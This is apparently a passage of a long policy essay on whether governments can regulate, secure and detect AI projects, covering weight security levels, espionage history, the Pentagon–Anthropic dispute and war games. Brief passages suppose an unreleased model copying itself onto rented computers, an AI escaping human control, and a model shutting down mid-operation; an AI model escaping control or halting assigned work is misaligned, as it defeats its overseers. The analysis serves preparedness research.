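Regulating aircraft resembles regulating AI in some ways. Aircraft makers know more about their planes than any inspector does, and regulators have to be willing to ground a product worth billions of dollars. Several arrangements have helped regulators. A new type of aircraft can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. A separate board investigates crashes and can criticise the FAA because it is outside the agency. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report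 mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them. Officials therefore hear about many errors that didn't kill anyone. By contrast, only about a quarter of the countries in the 2026 assessment had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

Airlines also largely shared the regulator's interest in safety, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. But an AI company may gain customers from a model that is risky in ways those customers can't see.

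Reports help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there more than 15,000 times in just over three years, and that the FAA had the data. The FAA had missed serious problems before, when it left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing.

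Aviation regulators also had decades to learn from millions of flights and many fatal crashes. Learning from accidents suits AI systems that fail often and on a small scale, such as medical software. It is much less useful against a failure that nobody survives, or during an intelligence explosion that is over within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, can reasonably use aviation as a model, but anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030 can't count on governments having decades to learn.

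### Testing governments before they are needed

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to work out what a government would have to do in an AI emergency in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They pair an action with a target, such as "contain" with "compute", and ask whether the pair would be needed in each of a wide range of scenarios. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let it order the computers' owner to switch them off?

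So far they have rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with no more than two ratings for each, so their results are illustrative. In their most demanding scenarios, where humans lose control of an AI, 12 of the 13 were indispensable. If a government had a 90 percent chance of managing each of the 12, and its chances at each were independent of the others, it would have only a 28 percent chance of managing all 12 (0.9¹²). In practice, a government that is good at one task is more likely to be good at others, which improves the odds. Even so, a government that does most things well could fail at a plan with many essential steps.

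Mengesha and colleagues list what governments need to be able to do, but leave for later whether any government can do it. Britain has begun to assess its own ability to respond to emergencies in general. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 kinds of response and, for the first time, included a red team to look for weaknesses. Hallett had recommended that outside experts do the same for pandemic exercises.

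The most convincing tests of how well a government carries out its decisions are ones that officials can fail. In 2015 undercover investigators got mock explosives and banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners had equipment, training, legal powers and a large budget, so a reviewer who checked only for those would have rated them highly.

Governments could test AI inspectors in the same way. Officials could ask inspectors to pick out a dangerous model from several harmless ones, without telling them which tests the developer had run. They could also order a real data centre to shut down at an hour's notice and time how long it took. The hardest evidence to get would be a case in which a regulator made a powerful company withdraw a profitable model, defended the decision in court and then checked that the company had complied.

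To test a register of chips, a government could have a separate team hide 200 of them behind false labels and shell companies, then count how many the inspectors found. Inspectors who could find only 98.5 percent of chips, the share that Plan A assumes, would have about a 5 percent chance of finding all 200. A perfect score would therefore be strong evidence that the inspectors met the plan's requirement, provided that the team hid the chips as cleverly as a hostile government would. If the inspectors found 150, the government would know that its register wasn't ready for a treaty. It could then fix the problems and repeat the test a year later with chips hidden in new places.

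## How well governments keep secrets and uncover those of others

Some AI strategies depend on governments keeping secrets, and others on governments uncovering them. Aschenbrenner's Project works only if the United States can keep its weights and research from Chinese intelligence. MAIM requires each country's spies to follow the other's progress, and Plan A requires investigators to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The easier it is to hide AI work, the better the Project's chances and the worse those of MAIM and Plan A. For example, a team that could hide 200 chips from inspectors would endanger a treaty, but its skills would be useful to a government running a secret AI project.

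A treaty can partly reconcile secrecy with verification, because inspectors can count chips without reading the weights stored on them. A government could in principle open its data centres to inspectors and still keep its models secret. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, a rival has to judge how capable those models are, and a spy who can read the test results can probably read the research notes too.

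### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, and most of those in the uranium factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on the project about two weeks after he became president. Germany and Japan never learned how far the work had got.

The Soviet Union, then an American ally, learned a great deal from at least four sources at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contact in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested it, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Historians often estimate that spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two. Historians identified one of the four sources, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. Britain's codebreakers had a similar record. Germany didn't discover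 during the war that thousands of people at Bletchley Park were reading its messages, but one of them, John Cairncross, was passing the results to Moscow.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to let its scientists discuss their work with each other, arguing that they would solve problems faster. This also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there who was spying for the Soviet Union, learn about his colleagues' work. Secrecy could also give the project away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

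Groves's rule makes sense arithmetically. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a one in 1,000 chance of passing it to a foreign government in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each person on a project has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one of them is disloyal is 2 percent for 20 people, 22 percent for 250 (about the number who know Agent-2's full abilities in AI 2027) and 63 percent for 1,000. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and vetting should lower the rate, but a large project needs extraordinarily loyal staff to keep a secret.

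### Personnel files, phone networks and hacking tools

Vetting people creates sensitive records that must themselves be kept secret. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. The records list debts, past drug use and relatives abroad, which a foreign intelligence agency would want to know before trying to recruit someone. A government that vetted thousands of AI researchers would have to protect the same sort of file on each of them.

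In 2024 American officials discovered that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies. The hackers reached the systems the companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The monitoring devices that Plan A would install in data centres could also give foreign spies a way in.

A defender of the Project could fairly reply that neither breach involved classified networks, where the government would presumably keep model weights. In November 2026, hackers got into an unclassified intelligence system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). A source said the breach did not affect classified systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). Attackers also hit Treasury and FBI systems that month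 (Ancell, 2026, *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach*).

But classified material has also leaked. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools belonging to the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Other hackers built one of the tools into WannaCry, a program that locked about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Model weights are more like those tools than like a bomb, because a copy works as well as the original and the owner may not notice the copying.

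### Security levels for model weights

The standard way to describe how well a company protects its weights is with the five security levels (SLs) from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). Each level is defined by the attackers it should usually stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for the report, which also lists 38 ways to steal weights, including phishing, bribery and armed break-ins.

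| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that makes copying weights difficult, two independent layers of security |
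| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

One of these measures is a limit on outgoing data. In AI 2027, spies take three terabytes in under two hours, which is more than 400 megabytes a second. If hardware capped everything leaving the storage machines at one megabyte a second, the same theft would take about 35 days, and the security team would have a decent chance of noticing. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely obstruct legitimate work.

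The Project would need SL5. A draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) assumes attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. In mid-2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. SL5 is defined only as a level at which someone "could plausibly" claim to stop most such attacks. A few of the experts RAND consulted doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state operation, while others thought SL3 measures might be enough against any attacker.

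Leading AI companies are at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale of security levels, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article. That fits Anthropic's description of the security standard it adopted in 2025, which was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company. The estimate may be too high for some developers. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their laptops, which SL2 already rules out, but expected the practice to fade.

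Outsiders mostly have to rely on what AI companies say about their own security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview because it was dangerous.

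So a Chinese agency that made stealing model weights its first priority could probably succeed at most of these companies today. There is no public evidence that any has done so. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of such operations they knew about never became public.

Research ideas are even harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, 2026) points out that an employee can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation or a few lines of code, which no limit on outgoing data would stop. Its main remedy, which Groves also used, is to divide the research so that few people know all of it. Against the most capable states, companies might also need isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel and remote work, some of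 which could take years to prepare. A company might reasonably fear that these measures would drive away its best researchers or, as Oppenheimer feared, slow the work.

### Weapons programmes missed and imagined

A government looking for a rival's programme can miss one that exists or believe in one that doesn't.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but several Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and the treaty had no inspectors to check it. Western governments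 learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

In that case an enormous staff kept a secret for well over a decade, which should be nearly impossible according to the arithmetic about leaks. Many of them knew only their own part of the work, and all of them lived in a country that was dangerous to betray and hard to leave. An American project could not rely on the same fear or on closed borders.

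Outsiders first underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes and then overestimated them. Before 1991 international inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, but missed a secret nuclear weapons programme, part of which was in other buildings at one of those sites. They uncovered it after the Gulf War, once they had the right to go almost anywhere. Analysts who remembered that failure then made the opposite mistake. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, American searchers found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

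UN inspectors had come closer to the truth. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out about 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. But Iraq had secretly destroyed its old weapons and could not prove it, so suspicious governments took its poor records as a sign of guilt. China could face the same suspicion if it lost track of some chips and could not show that they were broken.

Governments have found real programmes as well. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. The CIA had not yet taken account of this when it estimated that month that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. In 1992 international inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that it had extracted plutonium more often than it had admitted. In 2009 the American, British and French governments exposed an Iranian enrichment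 plant under a mountain near Qom. These examples leave out any programme that nobody has found, so they can't show how often governments succeed. But they suggest that governments do best when they have a physical trace or people on the ground, and worst when they have to infer a rival's intentions from a distance.

Missing fewer secret AI projects tends to mean raising more false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose a country has 500 large data centres, one of which is secretly training a forbidden model. A method that flags 90 percent of guilty sites and 5 percent of innocent ones will flag about 25 innocent sites and probably the guilty one, so each flagged site has only about a 3.5 percent chance of being guilty. That is accurate enough for a treaty, because inspectors can visit 26 sites, but far too inaccurate to justify the missile strikes that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) might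 require.

### What gives an AI project away

The largest AI projects are easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. Satellites can see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and the output of the few chip makers limits how many chips a secret project could own. But a government that hid 1.5 percent of its chips, the share that Plan A's investigators would miss, could spread them over ordinary-looking sites, and Chinese companies have already bought smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad.

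Discovering what a data centre is for is much harder. Training a model leaves nothing like radioactive dust, and from outside, a data centre training a model can look much the same as one answering customers' questions. Biopreparat's cover worked for the same reason, since a factory can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. Finding out whether a data centre is training models takes inspectors inside the building, as Plan A proposes.

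Trained models are even harder to find. A government cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model's weights the way it can destroy a missile in front of inspectors. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so a state that stole the weights would not need the kind of giant data centre that analysts look for in satellite images.

This leaves human sources, who exposed both Biopreparat and the Manhattan Project. Intelligence services could recruit engineers, and a treaty could protect whistleblowers. China would probably find it easier to recruit sources in the United States than the reverse, because American researchers change employers, travel and talk to journalists more freely. This imbalance might make American leaders more willing to accept inspections, which would give them access in China that their spies may lack.

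### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI revealed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

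The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. At least one other company, the internet company Cloudflare, heard before the public did. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that it had been "briefed on something" (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms, and said questions about who had made it were "for NSA" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). No public source shows when Britain was told, or whether other allies were.

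Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, which they made "in recent months" and reported "promptly". Without the dates, outsiders cannot work out how long the secret lasted. The two rival companies and the government evidently kept it long enough for officials to prepare guidance, which is a modest success.

The secret came out in pieces because the government could not warn people without revealing part of it. On 2 December the NSA (2026) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA's guidance told them to find and remove several older encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common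 families of encryption. A foreign mathematician now knows roughly where to look, much as Flyorov did when American physicists stopped publishing. Investors were guessing too, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin plunged that week.

Keeping the methods secret may not help for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and they acknowledge in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. If researchers elsewhere publish the same weaknesses within a few months, secrecy will have gained only that much time. A few months could still be valuable, because the companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain, by contrast, has kept its target of moving its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

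The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later, so it is already too late to protect some secrets. American codebreakers collected Soviet telegrams during the Second World War and read some of them years afterwards, which is how they caught Fuchs. A government that steals encrypted weights or research notes today might be able to read them in 2030, when they would be worth less but could still expose spies or hidden sites.

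The episode is weak evidence about the Project because it shows that the companies and the government could keep details from the public, while the Project would have to keep them from Chinese intelligence. If Chinese spies already had the methods, outsiders probably wouldn't know.

### Tests of hiding and finding

More convincing evidence would come from trials in which attackers and defenders both tried hard. To test whether a company could protect its model weights from theft, the government could store a worthless file of the same size under the same protection and pay a team of former intelligence officers to steal it. The team would need at least a year, a budget in the tens of millions of dollars, and permission to bribe staff and tamper with equipment. If it failed at several companies, the claim that they had reached SL4 would be credible. SL5 would remain doubtful, because the draft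 standard assumes an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion. If the team succeeded within weeks, any plan that depends on a long American lead should assume that China can take the weights whenever it wants.

The United States and Britain could test how well they uncover each other's secret AI projects. Each would secretly train a model of an agreed size on its own territory, and the other would try to locate the site and judge what the model could do. In the first round, the searchers could use satellites, electricity records and sales data, but not inspections. Organisers would have to count wrong accusations as well as misses. If the searchers found the site but misjudged the model, governments would have good reason to trust chip counts and little reason to trust red lines based on capability. A second round with inspectors would then show how much access a treaty needs.

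Allies would be easier to search than China, so a successful search there would be weaker evidence than a failed one. The hardest test would be whether inspectors working under a real agreement could find an undeclared data centre in China or the United States and have both governments accept the finding. Until then, the best guess from this record is that a state could hide a stolen model or a small project for years, but would struggle to hide the construction of one of the world's largest data centres.

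## Whether governments act as one

If inspectors found an undeclared data centre in China, they wouldn't know who had hidden it. Xi Jinping might have ordered it, or the army, a province or a company might have built it without telling him. Plans in which "China cheats" or "Washington responds" assume that the parts of a government act towards the same end.

### Three accounts of the missile crisis

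Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, examined this assumption in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. The two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Allison recounted the crisis three times, using a different model of how governments behave each time.

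The rational actor model treats a government as one person who compares the options and picks the one that best serves their goals. It explains well Khrushchev's decision to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba. American forces were much stronger around Cuba and had many more nuclear weapons that could reach the enemy's homeland. President Kennedy also offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Almost anyone in Khrushchev's position would have had good reason to accept.

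In the organisational model, governments do what their large organisations have routines for doing. Soviet crews in Cuba built their missile sites in the open, in the layout they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them. A single planner trying to keep the missiles secret would have camouflaged the sites.

In the bargaining model, officials with different jobs and interests argue until one option wins enough support. This model best explains the American naval blockade. Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike, which his generals wanted. His defence secretary and his brother Robert, the attorney general, pressed for something slower, and the air force could not promise to destroy every missile. After most of a week, enough of them could accept the blockade.

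Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that presidents choose their advisers and decide whom to listen to, so explaining decisions as bargaining among officials can excuse leaders from responsibility. The Cuban missile crisis partly supports him. On 27 October, Kennedy privately offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, although most of his advisers had argued against a trade, and he told only a few of them. But he could attend this closely to only a few things at once. On the same day, an American plane on a routine air-sampling flight strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another American plane without Moscow's permission. These incidents made both leaders look aggressive while they were trying to calm the crisis.

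### How AI plans picture Washington and Beijing

| Text | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Slow routines at first, then a single actor | Single actor |
| AI 2027 | Mostly bargaining, with 6–4 committee votes | Mostly a single actor, the General Secretary |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Single actor | Single actor |
| AI 2040 | Single actor, wise by stipulation | Single actor that tries to cheat |
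| MIRI's draft agreement | Single actor | Single actor |

Some simplification is unavoidable, because no scenario can include every ministry. International relations scholars simplify too. The editors' introduction to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, mostly discusses what "states" believe and fear. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's contribution is an exception. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and argue that companies would join for commercial reasons, such as access to lucrative markets. Such a plan depends less on governments' ability to command their companies.

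AI 2027 is the only text in the table that covers disputes within a government in detail, and it focuses mainly on the US government.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026, and President Trump banned its products across the government.

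Parts of the government kept using Anthropic's models despite the ban. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had Claude Mythos Preview. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. A memo on the ban had left room for this by allowing strictly limited waivers for national security (Breaking Defense, 2026). Technology chiefs at other agencies complained that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to get and use Mythos, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

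Then the Commerce Department started a separate dispute. On 12 June it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Later that month parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Within days Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and cleared Mythos for companies and agencies (Zimmermann 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*).

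When asked about Anthropic on 2 September, Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic." The next day the Pentagon's Emil Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) concluded that the administration was "not entirely aligned".

Allison's organisational model fits much of this. The Commerce Department feared that people would get round the AI models' safeguards to carry out cyberattacks, while Pentagon officials thought Anthropic was interfering with the chain of command, according to 杨's Chinese news report, *美商务部长称Anthropic已化解与政府分歧，五角大楼：仍将其列为供应链风险*. Each department was concerned with its usual responsibilities. There was also some bargaining. Curi reports that personality differences under Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the clash worse, and that the company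 gave his co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House.

The rational actor model can reasonably explain the NSA's position. A government may sensibly punish a supplier while using its best product, and the waivers suggest that officials had considered doing both. But the model doesn't explain why other agencies couldn't find out whether they were allowed to use the same product.

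The courts also disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

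These rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. 杨 explains in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫* that the law in the California case covers only opponents who might deliberately sabotage or infiltrate government systems, while the law in the Washington case defines risk more broadly and requires no bad motive. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but stop the administration from shutting Anthropic out of everything else. The two courts did disagree on whether the government had retaliated.

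Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. Morse thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

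For most of 2026, nobody could have said what the American government's policy was towards Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI companies. A Chinese analyst would have found good evidence both that Washington was shutting Anthropic out and that it was supplying Anthropic's models to its intelligence agencies. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which each side has to infer the other's intentions from its actions. But some of the division was valuable. The judge who blocked the ban was doing a court's job of checking the executive, and anyone worried about a president having sole control of superintelligence should want courts to keep that power.

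### Washington and the states

American states have their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. California then required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the president needs a court to strike it down or Congress to override it. Congress has not passed the three-year override proposed in a June 2026 draft bill.

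This quarrel is a smaller obstacle to a treaty than it might seem, because a valid federal law or treaty overrides conflicting state laws, and the states leading on frontier AI have mostly wanted stricter rules than the administration did. The quarrel would do more harm to Aschenbrenner's Project, which has to build very quickly, because states and counties control many of the permits for land, water and power. The Supreme Court has also ruled that the federal government cannot order state officials to enforce federal rules, so a federal regulator short of inspectors would have to ask California for help, and California could refuse.

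### How far Beijing's orders reach

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988) found that the Chinese state did not act as one on large energy projects, a pattern scholars call fragmented authoritarianism. Ministries and provinces of equal rank could not give each other binding orders. Projects moved forward by bargaining, or stalled until a top leader stepped in. Officials argued about the Three Gorges Dam for decades.

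Xi has since moved decisions into Communist Party commissions that he and close allies lead, including one for science and technology set up in 2023. The older research therefore probably exaggerates today's divisions at the top. It is still more accurate about lower levels of government, because local governments account for about 85 percent of China's public spending.

China's central government often uses campaigns to get local officials to act. Leaders name one urgent goal, and officials who miss it risk their careers. Campaigns get fast results, but officials go too far. In 2017, northern China rushed to replace coal heating with gas. The air became cleaner that winter, but some places removed the coal stoves before the gas arrived, and children at several schools in Hebei had lessons outdoors because it was warmer in the sun. The environment ministry had to let people burn coal again.

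Chinese local governments and companies announced more than 500 AI data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review*, citing Chinese media, reported that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was idle. A count of China's chips would include those in idle data centres, but these centres are of little use to a national project if they are in the wrong places or have the wrong chips.

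China's state chip funding has led to waste and corruption. China set up a national fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then roughly $22 billion. In 2022 anti-corruption authorities investigated several people connected with the fund, including its president, Ding Wenwu. In 2025 a court gave Zhao Weiguo, the former head of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group the fund had backed, a suspended death sentence for corruption. In Wuhan, a district government supported a planned 128-billion-yuan factory whose founders had no experience making chips, and the project collapsed without producing any for sale.

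But the national fund also invested in SMIC, which made a fairly advanced processor for a Huawei phone in 2023 despite American export controls. A rich state can waste a lot of money and still get much of what it wanted. Corruption in the chip funds is therefore better evidence that a Chinese AI project would be expensive than that it would fail.

China's exit from its zero-Covid policy gives more reason to doubt that Beijing can manage something complicated. For nearly three years local officials had enforced a simple, measurable goal. In November 2022 Beijing told them to relax the controls while still preventing outbreaks. Cities interpreted this differently, protests broke out, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the controls. Only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster vaccine, and pharmacies ran out of fever medicine. Officials reported about 60,000 hospital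 deaths in the next five weeks, while several outside estimates put the toll above a million. The government could impose the policy on the whole country and abandon it almost overnight, but it hadn't prepared for the policy to end.

On this record, AI 2027 is fairly believable when it has Beijing gather chips and researchers in one zone, since campaigns achieve countable goals of that sort. It probably overrates central control when it has rival companies soon sharing their best secrets. Practical needs have hindered even chip policy. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips, and that the company went back to Nvidia's for training after technical failures.

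Plan A depends on Beijing knowing what its own provinces and army units are doing, which is harder than giving them orders. In 2017, Liaoning province admitted that it had falsified its financial figures for years. If a province or army unit hid chips in the same way, Xi could sign a false declaration in good faith. Friedman doubts that China would disclose work linked to its military, but even if Xi wanted to, Beijing might be unable to disclose all of it.

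### War games

The AI Futures Project says that about 25 tabletop exercises informed AI 2027. In such exercises, people play leaders and respond to one another's moves. With a dozen players, the organisers will probably assign the whole of China to one or two people, so the exercise is unlikely to show parts of the government disobeying its leaders. This may help explain why the Chinese government is so orderly in the scenario.

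Other exercises separate companies from governments. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology firms developing ever more powerful AI. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) report the observations of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. Players had difficulty reconciling national interests with those of the companies. They often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. These observations were made without a comparison group.

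In one RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, players acting as the president's senior national security officials faced AI-driven cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign government, terrorists or an AI that had escaped human control. In a real crisis, agencies might disagree about the cause for weeks, and each would have a reason to favour the explanation that put it in charge.

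The Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. They read a background paper, then split into groups to discuss scenarios for 2030 that ranged from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence nobody could control. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) summarises what participants said without naming speakers.

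Participants who imagined the United States in sole control of superintelligence foresaw power struggles inside the country, from the nationalisation of the company's system to a military coup. Those who imagined China in sole control discussed Taiwan, surveillance and whether Beijing would keep its success secret, but the summary mentions no struggle inside China. This isn't surprising, since Canadian experts know more about American politics, but AI 2027 has the same imbalance. The group discussing a stall worried that institutional inertia would make security services miss important changes, and recommended better coordination between departments. But participants didn't have to coordinate anything themselves, because the workshop was a discussion in which no opponent responded and no decision had consequences.

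Role-play can reveal problems that planners would rather ignore. In Sigma II, a 1964 Pentagon war game, bombing North Vietnam did not make it give in, and the real bombing campaign that began the following year failed too. But a game cannot show how often something would happen. In AI games, the facilitators decide which actions succeed, the players usually attend because they take AI seriously, and orders take effect as soon as someone announces them. Games are therefore better at imitating the bargaining of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 than accidents like the routine U-2 flight that strayed into Soviet airspace during it.

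### When a crisis unites a government

Frightened governments sometimes unite, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States agreed on an enemy much faster than it got its agencies to work together. Three days after the attacks, Congress authorised military force by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. Before the attacks, the CIA and the FBI had failed to share information about hijackers who were already in the country. Congress also merged 22 agencies into a Department of Homeland Security, but the department did not open until about 18 months after the attacks.

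The Senate passed the main American Covid relief bill by 96 votes to 0, yet in the same weeks states were bidding against each other and the federal government for ventilators. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European Union governments agreed within days to freeze the Russian central bank's reserves. They did not agree on an oil embargo until June, and they exempted pipeline oil to satisfy Hungary.

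In these cases, governments united fastest when the threat was obvious and the first step was to spend money or punish an outsider. They became less united once they had to divide the costs among themselves. An AI disaster might have no clear culprit, and the remedy would probably hurt some of the country's richest companies.

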